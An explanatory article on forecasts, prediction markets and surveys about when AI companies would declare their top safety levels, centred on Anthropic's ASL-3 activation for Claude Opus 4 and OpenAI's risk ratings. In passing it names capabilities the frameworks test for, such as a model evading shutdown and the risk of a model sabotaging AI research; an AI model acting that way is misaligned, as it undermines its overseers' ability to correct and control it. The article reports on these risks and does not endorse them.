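# Forecasts and Prediction Markets on When AI Labs Will Need Their Strongest Safeguards

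## How safety thresholds work and how their dates are forecast

A scaling policy is an AI company's published rules for which safeguards it must have, based on what its models can do. Anthropic released the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company wrote its rules voluntarily, tests its own models against them, decides what the results mean, and can rewrite the rules.

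Since 2023, forecasters have tried to predict when the strictest parts of these policies will take effect. They have answered surveys, pooled their estimates on forecasting websites and bet on prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A typical question asks whether a named company will announce a named safety level before a given date. Much of the uncertainty is about what the company will choose to announce and how the question is worded, rather than how capable AI will be.

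### From a threshold to a safeguard

Every policy is built on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, the first threshold is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them with catastrophic results. Researchers call this novice uplift. Under the matching threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), help counts only if it goes meaningfully beyond what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Both companies place expert uplift, which is help for people who already have the training, at a higher threshold because it could lead to weapons that nobody has made before.

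Then the company tests the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November 2026, Anthropic gave participants 16 hours to work on hard scientific problems with the model's help, and graders assessed their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the results. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agreed, but described such marginal calls as "a function of vibes" and asked what higher number would have changed the verdict.

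The complaint is fair, but Anthropic has a reason for leaving the number out. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, arguing that they might miss new risks or overstate old ones, and that its most accurate tests changed too often to write into a policy. This makes forecasting harder, because nobody outside the company can predict the date of the announcement just by extending a benchmark trend.

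OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings involve the same kind of judgement. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, and the model ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved. OpenAI still gave GPT-6.2 Astra its top rating, Critical. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold, which covers "many" hardened systems, not all, but another company with the same figures might have waited.

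The last step is a decision by designated people. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the dangers of its models.

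### Turning safeguards on without being sure

Dangerous-capability tests are better at showing that a model can do something than at showing that it cannot. A model may do badly because it lacks the ability or because testers did not find the right way to prompt it. Companies have therefore put the burden on showing that a model is safe. Under the 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model without stronger safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Any other model needed those safeguards before release, even if tests had not shown that it had passed a threshold.

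In precautionary activation, a company turns on stronger safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, without saying that it has. Anthropic first activated its third safety level as a precaution, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

OpenAI's release of Astra in 2026 is the clearest dated example, because the company published a note at each stage. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in the unreleased model. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent, and it paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the threshold, the first model the company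 had placed there. Two days later, OpenAI released the model broadly with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI took 25 days to go from saying it "cannot rule out" that a model had Critical capability to saying that the model "meets" the threshold. A market on whether OpenAI would declare a Critical model by the end of August would have resolved No, while one on whether it would strengthen safeguards because of possible Critical capability would have resolved Yes, even though the model and its abilities were the same. A question about a halt in development would have been harder to settle. The 2025 framework says OpenAI will halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August it paused some activities and continued others, so someone would have had to decide whether that counted as a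 halt.

A company may also conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold but still take some of the measures that crossing it would require. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, of the kind that crossing the threshold would have required.

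### The ladders

Anthropic and OpenAI have changed the names of their safety levels since 2023, and old forecasting questions use the old names. Anthropic's AI Safety Level (ASL) numbers first applied to both models and safeguards. From October 2024 they applied only to safeguards, and separate codes such as CBRN-3 (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) marked capabilities. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has used ASL numbers only for safeguards it already has. OpenAI began with four risk levels (Low, Medium, High and Critical) and in April 2025 kept only High and Critical. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold below each one, so that tests give a warning before a model reaches the critical level.

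| Company and level | Older name | What sets it off | What it demands | Declared by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | CBRN-3 | Significant help for people with basic training | ASL-3 protections: filters on dangerous requests, access controls, jailbreak testing, security controls | Safeguards on since May 2025 |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Roughly CBRN-4, tied to ASL-4 | Model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists | At least ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers on early detection | Not declared |
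| Anthropic: AI research | AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | AI could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment checks, outside review | Met, November 2026 |
| OpenAI: High | High (third of four levels) | Novice uplift with known weapons; automated cyberattacks; the equivalent of a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Security controls during development, and misuse safeguards before release where misuse is the danger | Biology and chemistry; AI self-improvement (November 2026) |
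| OpenAI: Critical | Critical (fourth of four) | Novel weapons; unaided attacks on many hardened systems; a generation of AI progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Safeguards during development as well; a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Cybersecurity (September 2026) |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels | Same name since 2024 | Separate levels for weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and other dangers | Protection against theft of the model; a safety case before release | Alert threshold for weapons uplift (August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) |

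OpenAI's ratings can differ between sibling models. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026. Both are rated Critical for cybersecurity, but only Astra is rated High for AI self-improvement, according to the system card (the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests) quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic makes similar distinctions. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), but applies expanded biological safeguards first introduced for a stronger line of models.

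Thresholds with similar names can differ widely. Anthropic's AI research threshold involves a doubling of the pace of progress. One test for OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. Someone who expects AI to make research three times faster by some date should expect it to cross Anthropic's threshold by then but not to meet that OpenAI test.

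The wording also changes within a single company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in February 2026, based its novel-weapons threshold on significant help to groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and on damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic replaced this with a threshold that is harder to meet in one respect, because the model must substitute for the specialists themselves, and easier in another, because the harm need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A question written in March about "Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold" therefore referred to a different threshold by June, unless it specified the policy version.

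### Who makes the forecasts

Forecasts of these events come from four kinds of source, and they fail in different ways.

Metaculus is a website, founded in 2015, where volunteers enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. It combines their forecasts into a community median that gives recent forecasts more weight. For a "when" question, each person enters a probability curve over possible dates, and the site pools the curves. Questions usually have long resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is Yes, No or void. Forecasters don't need money to take part, so even a niche question about one company's policy can attract dozens of them. Some forget to update their forecasts, so old ones remain.

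On play-money markets, of which Manifold is the best known, users bet with a site currency. Anyone can write a question, and questions often appear within hours of a rumour. A formula updates the price after each bet, so the market always shows a probability, but one determined user can move it a long way when few others are betting. The person who wrote the question normally also decides how it resolves, which becomes a problem if the company's announcement is ambiguous.

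Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, are real-money markets. The main argument for trusting them is that traders can profit by correcting prices they think are wrong. This argument is weaker for obscure questions, where the possible profit may be too small to justify the time it takes to read a safety policy. Company employees may know the answer in advance, and if they trade on it, whether or not the rules allow it, the price can become more accurate for reasons outsiders can't see. Kalshi settles contracts under its own rules, while Polymarket has sent disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a crypto token.

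Surveys and expert panels are the fourth source. An organiser picks the respondents, who may be biologists, AI researchers or superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments), and reports their median or average answer. Panels can answer questions that markets handle badly, such as "if a model passes this test, how much does the risk rise?", and respondents can explain their reasoning. But unlike market prices, which adjust the morning a company publishes a system card, survey results don't change as new information comes out.

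### Reading a price

A standard contract pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A buyer who pays 20 cents gains 80 cents or loses 20, and breaks even on average when the probability p satisfies 0.80p = 0.20(1 − p), which gives p = 0.20. The price in cents is therefore the implied probability in percent.

A contract's price is only a rough guide to the probability of an event. Money in a contract cannot earn interest elsewhere, so with rates at 4%, a trader who is 95% sure of an event a year away should pay only about 91 cents for a contract that pays $1, unless the exchange pays interest on the stake. Fees lower the price the trader should pay further.

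A bigger problem is that questions about safety levels trade thinly. The bid is the highest price anyone will currently pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone will sell. If the bid is 12 cents and the ask is 30, a website may show the midpoint, 21%. But traders who believe the chance is 14% or 28% have no reason to trade, because they would expect to lose money by selling at 12 or buying at 30. The market has therefore established only a range from 12% to 30%. The last traded price can also mislead, because it may predate the latest news.

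Exchanges often list several contracts on the same event with different deadlines, known as strikes, and together these give a spread of dates. Suppose that contracts on a company's announcement cost 10 cents for a deadline of 1 April, 25 cents for 1 July, 45 cents for 1 October and 60 cents for 1 January. The first price implies a 10% chance before April. Subtracting each price from the next gives 15% for April to June, 20% for July to September and 15% for October to December. The remaining 40% is for "later or never", which can't be divided further using these prices. The even-odds date is when the total reaches 50%, a third of the way from October to January, or about 1 November. If the January contract cost 45 cents instead, the total would not reach 50% by the last deadline, and any even-odds date would be a guess about a period that no contract covers.

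If the announcement hasn't happened by October, the chance of it coming in the last quarter is 15 out of the remaining 55, or about 27%. That is about the same as the quarter before, when the chance was 20 out of 75. The last quarter's share of the total probability is smaller, 15% against 20%, because less probability remains by then. These shares come from subtracting one price from another, so errors in the two prices can add up. If each price could be off by five cents either way, a 15-point share could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points.

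### Three probabilities in one number

For a market to end Yes on a question such as "Will company X announce its top safety level by December?", three things ordinarily have to happen. The company must have a model with the ability before the deadline. It must say so. And its statement must match the resolution criteria. The chain rule of probability turns this into a product:

P(Yes) = P(capability reached in time) × P(company declares it, given that) × P(declaration fits the wording, given both)

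For example, a forecaster might think there is a 70% chance that a model will have the ability by a December deadline, a 60% chance that the company will then declare it in time, and an 80% chance that the declaration will satisfy the question. The forecast would be 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%. A reader who takes a headline figure of 34% as the chance that dangerous AI arrives by December would be off by a factor of two, because the forecaster puts that chance at 70%.

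Nobody can work out a trader's separate estimates from the 34% alone. One trader might be almost certain of the ability (95%), think the company will probably hold back (a 45% chance that it acts), and keep the same 80% for wording. Another might doubt the ability (40%) but trust both the company (95%) and the question's wording (90%). Both arrive at about 34%, so they would have no reason to trade with each other, even though they disagree sharply about the ability and the company.

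Different news affects different factors, and the forecast can move even if no model's capabilities change. If the company warns that its next model may reach the level, the second factor might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, which raises the forecast to 50%. If the company instead rewrites its policy and retires the level's name, the third factor might drop from 0.8 to 0.2, which lowers the forecast to 8%.

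Timing depends mostly on the second factor. A model may have an ability in March that its makers discover in April and publish in June. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, and a published discussion within 30 days of deciding that an internal model posed significant risks beyond those of its public ones. If a question's deadline falls after a model has the ability but before the company announces it, the question resolves No even though the model already has the ability.

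The third factor is harder to estimate than it looks, because companies make statements that question writers did not foresee. "Cannot rule out" statements are one example. Another is Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that its AI research threshold had been met, which it based on expected progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that the system card for Anthropic's newest model, dated a day earlier, said that model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's trajectory and the second is about a single model, so question writers have to specify in advance which kind counts.

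The formula also leaves out Yes outcomes caused by precaution. It gives the chance that all three things happen, but a question can resolve Yes without the first if a company declares a level, or turns on its safeguards, for a model that never had the ability. In the invented case, suppose that in the 30% of futures without the ability there is a 20% chance of such a false alarm, and an 80% chance that it counts toward a Yes. That adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.048, raising the total from 34% to 38%. The extra term can be much larger for questions about safeguards, where acting early is the stated policy.

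### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

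Because the score squares the error, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance and says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better.

The score depends only on how the question resolves. Suppose the forecaster at 34% was right about the model and the company, but the question resolved No because the announcement used a different name for the level. The score would be 0.12, which looks respectable, and it would be the same if no model had come near the threshold. Small samples are a further problem, because a single announcement settles every strike in a set. Six resolved contracts on one company's declaration are therefore much closer to one test of the forecasters than to six.

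## Markets on Anthropic's ASL-3 and the release of Claude Opus 4

ASL-3 was the first of the upper safety levels to have both prediction markets and an actual announcement. Users of Manifold, a play-money site, began trading on it in late 2023, soon after Anthropic published its first policy, and most of their markets copied the policy's definition. A system was ASL-3 if it could "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with tools such as search engines and textbooks, or if it showed "low-level autonomous capabilities". Anthropic changed its scheme in October 2024, but the markets kept the old definition, and the May 2025 announcement fitted some of them badly.

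### What each market required

Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* had the strictest wording. It would resolve Yes if, by the end of 2025, Anthropic or its leaders publicly asserted, "clearly, credibly, and without hedging", that one of the company's systems was ASL-3. Otherwise it would resolve No on 1 January 2026. Even after Claude Opus 4 came out, only 36 people had traded on the market, for a total of Ṁ1,845 in mana, Manifold's currency, which is less than two new accounts receive for free.

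Newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) opened two larger markets on Manifold that left more to his own judgement. *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3* drew 74 traders and about Ṁ12,000 in trades, and *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* drew 60 traders and about Ṁ18,000. Any company's model could count if a substantial group of outside testers had access to it. Mowshowitz promised to give Anthropic's statements a lot of weight but reserved the right to overrule them. He took "low-level autonomous capabilities" to mean that reasonable people would be tempted to give a model real tasks with real stakes, expecting a worthwhile result.

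Another user made several related markets on the details. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system* was about the quarter in which the first model Anthropic found to be ASL-3 finished training, even if the company reported the finding much later. It had 13 traders and Ṁ1,126 in trades. In Manifold's *The first Anthropic-trained AI system to qualify as ASL-3*, 21 traders staked Ṁ2,044 on whether the first such model would qualify because of misuse risk rather than autonomy. They put the chance that it would be misuse at 90%.

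That price looks obvious in hindsight, but some traders had thought autonomy was the easier route to ASL-3. One of them argued on the main market that a model would probably meet the autonomy criterion by 2025, and quoted the test from Anthropic's first policy, a set of tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and reached the warning level if it passed half of the tasks. Anthropic then rewrote the policy. *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum post on the change, quotes the new text, which made this level of autonomy only a "checkpoint". Anthropic would aim to have the ASL-3 security standard in place, or nearly so, by the time a model got there, but only a harder threshold, for autonomous AI research, would require it. After that change, a model could pass the old test without giving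 traders who had bought Yes a claim to a payout.

To address this, the maker of the misuse market restated its rule in the new terms on 1 May 2025. The market would resolve Yes if Anthropic claimed to have passed its weapons threshold before its thresholds for AI research or for software engineering tasks of two to eight hours. The main market kept its 2023 definition.

### Prices before and after Opus 4

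The price in the end-of-2024 market never implied that an early ASL-3 model was likely. Links from other markets recorded it at 13% and at 20%. One trader bought Yes at 35%, citing a press report in which a chief executive who had seen a version of GPT-5 called it "materially better". Another quoted Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who had guessed on the forum Hacker News that there was a 50% chance of ASL-3 within six to nine months. The price had fallen to 4% by late in the year, and Mowshowitz settled the market No on 1 January 2025. This was partly because the model had to be released. One trader thought that OpenAI's o3 might qualify, but it was not yet out.

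The twin for 2025 stood at 53% when it had 49 traders and at 81% when it had 53, both before Opus 4.

Snapshots of the main market are undated, so the order of its prices has to be inferred. The 20-trader price came before the 27-trader one, because the number of people who have ever traded can only go up. The comments show whether traders already knew about Opus 4. Manifold also lists related questions and their current prices beside each market, so the page for *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* gives two more prices for the main market.

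| Price of Yes | Traders | Mana traded | What dates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 20 | Ṁ781 | Before Opus 4; no comments about it |
| 65% | | | An Anthropic search product was still an open question |
| 72% | 27 | Ṁ1,027 | Before Opus 4, and later than the 59% |
| 75% | | | A question on an Anthropic reasoning model "before March 2025" was still open |
| 93% | | | Probably just after the Opus 4 announcement |
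| 89% | 36 | Ṁ1,845 | After the maker decided to wait before settling |
| 37% | | | After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 |

The 37% comes from a footnote in *AI and Biological Risk*, a newsletter post on when AI will be able to help with biological weapons. The 93% appeared beside Manifold's market *When will there first be a credible report*. Traders there had by then put 76% on the second quarter of 2025, so they must have seen the announcement or been very sure it was coming.

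The date of the 89% figure is less certain. It could come from the days after the announcement, or from the end of the year, after the market had recovered from 37%. The comments beside it don't mention Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November, so the earlier date seems more likely. If so, traders raised the probability from about 60% to the low nineties, kept it there for a while after the market's creator decided to wait, and then lost confidence over the summer.

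### What Anthropic declared on 22 May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that day with its ASL-3 safeguards active, the first time it had used them. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company had "not yet determined" whether the model had passed the threshold that requires those safeguards. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger as it had for every earlier model, partly because a trial of bioweapons planning had measured a 2.53-fold uplift, and it wanted to study the question further.

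The safeguards were in full operation. Classifiers, separate programs trained on synthetic examples, monitored prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A bug bounty paid outsiders to look for ways around them. Anthropic aimed these measures at long, multi-step help with a weapon, not at single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. It also put in place more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (its numerical parameters). Two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing network traffic made it slow to move such a large file out of Anthropic's systems.

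Anthropic had started preparing the ASL-3 protections before it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but the company had said it expected that a model in the near future might. Anthropic also might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 fell short of the threshold.

### Does "cannot rule out" count?

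Because Anthropic had announced that it had activated the ASL-3 standards, the maker of the main market told traders that the market would settle Yes the next morning unless somebody objected. One trader objected that Anthropic was specifically not claiming that Opus 4 was ASL-3, quoting its statement that it had not determined whether the model was. The rules required a statement without hedging, and the maker agreed that this was "a significant an[d] relevant form of hedging", so the maker decided to wait until Anthropic reached a final determination about the model.

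Mowshowitz considered the same sentence and reached the opposite decision, settling this market Yes on 23 May, one day after the release. A trader who had bet Ṁ2,750 on Yes, more than the main market's entire volume, had asked for a payout. An opponent with Ṁ50 on No answered that the market was about a model having "ASL-3 level capabilities", which was different from being subject to ASL-3 safety measures. Another participant agreed that there was not yet enough evidence. The argument that prevailed was that a model is ASL-3 if the company has to deploy the ASL-3 precautions, because "that's how actual danger works".

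Both market creators followed their own rules. The main market's rules required an unhedged assertion, and Anthropic had explicitly hedged, so resolving it Yes in May would have been a mistake. Mowshowitz had promised only to use his best judgement on whether a released model met the 2023 definition, which required a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse. Claude Opus 4 is a reasonable candidate because Anthropic could not rule out such an increase.

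The argument for Yes has a weakness. Anthropic had to deploy the precautions because it had not shown that Opus 4 was far enough from the threshold, not because it had found the model dangerous. A company with poor tests would switch on its safeguards for a given model earlier than a company with good tests. Under the reasoning that won Mowshowitz's market, the same model would then count as ASL-3 at the first company and safe at the second.

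However, a final determination might never come. Once the safeguards were on, a finding that Opus 4 had passed the threshold would not have changed how Anthropic had to treat it. Only a finding that it had not passed would have reduced the company's work, and by then Anthropic was already training successors. A forecast on a question that requires a final determination is therefore partly a forecast of whether Anthropic will finish assessing an ageing model.

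This probably explains why the main market traded at 93% in the spring and 37% a few months later. The bar for settlement had changed because the maker had ruled out the obvious candidate, and traders now had to guess whether Anthropic would drop its hedge before 31 December. No news in between suggested that Opus 4 was less capable than people had thought.

People outside the markets also argued about the distinction between an ASL-3 model and a model that only has ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic's first policy had tied promises to the arrival of ASL-3 models. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article published after the release, argued that the company may have abandoned one of its earliest promises, on ASL-4. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on which kind of model Opus 4 was.

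### Opus 4.5 and the settlements

The maker of the misuse market had also declined to settle on Opus 4, calling the case "a bit dicey" but concluding "not yet". On 24 November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The weapons section of its system card included the sentence "As a result, we determined ASL-3 safeguards were appropriate." The maker complained that the system cards were "fairly confusing" about whether a model had qualified, but thought Opus 4.5 seemed to qualify much more clearly than earlier models. The maker saw nothing as clear on autonomy or software engineering. Manifold traders had 24 hours to object before the maker settled the misuse market as Yes. The page now lists the top traders' profits, as Manifold does for settled markets, and the largest was Ṁ219.

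The new sentence is firmer than the one in May because it contains a determination, but the determination is still about safeguards. Since October 2024 ASL numbers had applied only to safeguards, so Anthropic no longer had reason to call a *model* ASL-3. Even if Anthropic had announced that Opus 4.5 was past its weapons threshold, a strict reader of the main market could have insisted on No, while a more relaxed reader would have taken passing the threshold as the modern equivalent of being ASL-3. The snapshots of the main market stop before its final settlement, when its maker was still waiting for Anthropic.

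The maker of the misuse market ran several others and did not treat Opus 4 the same way in all of them. Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, with 12 traders and Ṁ5,306 in trades, accepted a disclosure by any credible research institution, followed by a six-month wait in case an older model turned out to have qualified. The maker treated the May announcement as a provisional ASL-3 disclosure and began the wait, on the condition that the announcement would no longer count if Anthropic re-evaluated the model as ASL-2. Anthropic did not, and the market settled on 24 November as "Other", meaning that the model had finished training outside the listed quarters, which ended with the first quarter of 2025.

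The difference between "provisionally yes" and "not yet" is defensible, because a doubtful announcement can be accepted and corrected later in a market with a built-in wait, whereas the misuse market would have paid out at once. But the maker's markets also disagreed about which model came first. In Manifold's *How many FLOPs will go into training the first ASL-3 model?*, on the amount of computation used in training, the maker counted Opus 4.5 as the first ASL-3 model. In the market on the training quarter, the same person had announced on 25 May 2025 that Opus 4 would decide the outcome. Anthropic had not published when it finished training Opus 4, so a poll of users would supply a best guess. The poll was to start about three months later, which left time for Anthropic to reverse its provisional decision.

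### The dates traders had priced

The market on the first credible report that a system was ASL-3 came closest to the actual date. In an early snapshot with only seven traders, Manifold's probabilities were 42% for all quarters up to March 2025 combined, 10% for April to June, 7% for July to September and 40% for later dates. By the method described earlier, the even-odds date is around 12 June 2025, three weeks after the announcement. This is less impressive than it sounds, because traders had spread their bets so thinly that no quarter before October 2025 got more than 11%, and the correct one got 10%.

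Prices on the training quarter implied an earlier date. When the market had 11 traders, they put 60% on quarters up to the end of 2024, with an even-odds date in late November. With two more traders and another Ṁ520, that total fell to 49% and the first quarter of 2025 rose from 10% to 30%, which moved the even-odds date to about New Year. Opus 4 cannot have finished training after 22 May 2025, so if it is the model that counts, the traders were too early by a few months at most. If its training ended in April or May, the winning answer was "Other", at 16%, because nobody had added the second quarter of 2025 as an option. "Other" also wins under the market creator's later view that Opus 4.5 was the first ASL-3 model.

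Nobody updated these prices after the market's creator announced that Opus 4 would settle it. The prices still implied an 18% chance that the model had finished training before July 2024, including 4% for the last quarter of 2023, about a year and a half before its release. A trader could have bet against those quarters almost without risk, for a few dozen mana.

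## The 2025 survey on OpenAI's risk levels

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demonstrations of AI, ran a survey with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Respondents forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025, including scores on five benchmarks, OpenAI's ratings in four risk categories, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. After the organisers filtered the data, there were 421 respondents, compared with the few dozen Manifold traders betting on Anthropic's ASL-3 at the time.

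AI Digest ran its *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* to record expectations before the results came in, when people were arguing over whether AI progress was hitting a wall. Respondents could skip any question, and their answers stayed private unless they chose to share them.

### Who answered

The organisers recruited most respondents through posts on X and AI Digest's monthly newsletter, according to a review of the results by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Some had strong records, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who finished 14th, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less.

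They also expected AI to advance quickly and feared the consequences. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% thought so by 2040. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%. Despite these views, they expected OpenAI to call a model dangerous on biological weapons later than it actually did.

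### The four questions

OpenAI's 2023 framework rated each model from Low to Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion (the ability to change people's beliefs) and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to evade shutdown and improve itself. The questions were about "pre-mitigation" scores, which describe a model before OpenAI adds safeguards. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 31 December 2025, OpenAI would report a higher score than it had given o1-preview, its newest reasoning model at the time. The group forecast is the median answer.

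| Category | o1-preview's level | Level needed for Yes | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | 60% | Yes (Deep Research, February 2025) | 0.16 |
| CBRN | Medium | High | 30% | Yes (ChatGPT agent, July 2025) | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium | High | 40% | Void | |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | 65% | Yes (o3-mini, January 2025) | 0.1225 |

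The organisers' pages give different starting levels. In a May 2025 update, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) listed o1-preview as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while the Epoch AI review has these the other way round. OpenAI's system card for o1-preview (2024) supports the review, giving Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. If the May list had been right, the cybersecurity question would have been settled before anyone answered it, and the CBRN rating would have needed to rise two levels instead of one. The mistake did not affect the outcomes, because each question specified the level required.

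Two of the survey's questions had answers within weeks. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the survey closed, OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini Medium on autonomy because of its improved coding and research engineering. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level on autonomy. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which covers a tool that carries out long research tasks on the web, is dated 25 February. The organisers cite that model's Medium rating for cybersecurity as settling the cybersecurity question.

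### A new framework halfway through

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework that all four questions used. The new version tracked three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* contained the first ratings under it, and neither model reached High in any category. The new framework dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would address through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

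On 8 May, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN and persuasion questions would both resolve as ambiguous, because the new framework tracked CBRN differently and did not track persuasion. The organisers changed their decision on CBRN before publishing the results and resolved that question Yes. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method, and therefore stayed anonymous on the leaderboard, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

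Resolving the question Yes was the better decision. Under the 2023 definition, a model was High if it either helped an expert develop a novel threat or gave people with basic training enough help to create a known type of weapon. The 2025 framework kept help for novices at High and moved help with novel weapons up to Critical, so a model that meets the new High definition should also meet the old one. But a model could have met the old definition by helping experts without meeting the new one, so the organisers would have had a reason to void the question if OpenAI had rated nothing High by December. They could not know in May whether that would happen, and they would have done better to wait.

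The persuasion question is harder to resolve. A literal reading points to No, because OpenAI did not report a High score by the deadline. But respondents assumed OpenAI would keep publishing the rating they were forecasting. Voiding the question avoided penalizing or rewarding them for a policy change that few could have foreseen.

### The first High rating in biology

OpenAI first applied a High rating in biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web and use a computer terminal. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says that OpenAI decided to "treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry as a "precautionary approach", without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Epoch AI's review suggests that a later model, GPT-5.2, met the standard for helping novices.

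Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, repeated this to Fortune (2025), and a colleague said that releasing the model without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI trained the agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and added systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review. In August it also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, "similarly to ChatGPT agent", according to OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5*.

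OpenAI's position was much the same as Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. The creator of Manifold's main ASL-3 market had refused to resolve it based on Anthropic's statement because the rules required an assertion "without hedging". The survey, however, only required OpenAI to report a score. A strict reader could still object that treating a model as High is different from scoring it High, but OpenAI gave no other kind of High rating in biology that year.

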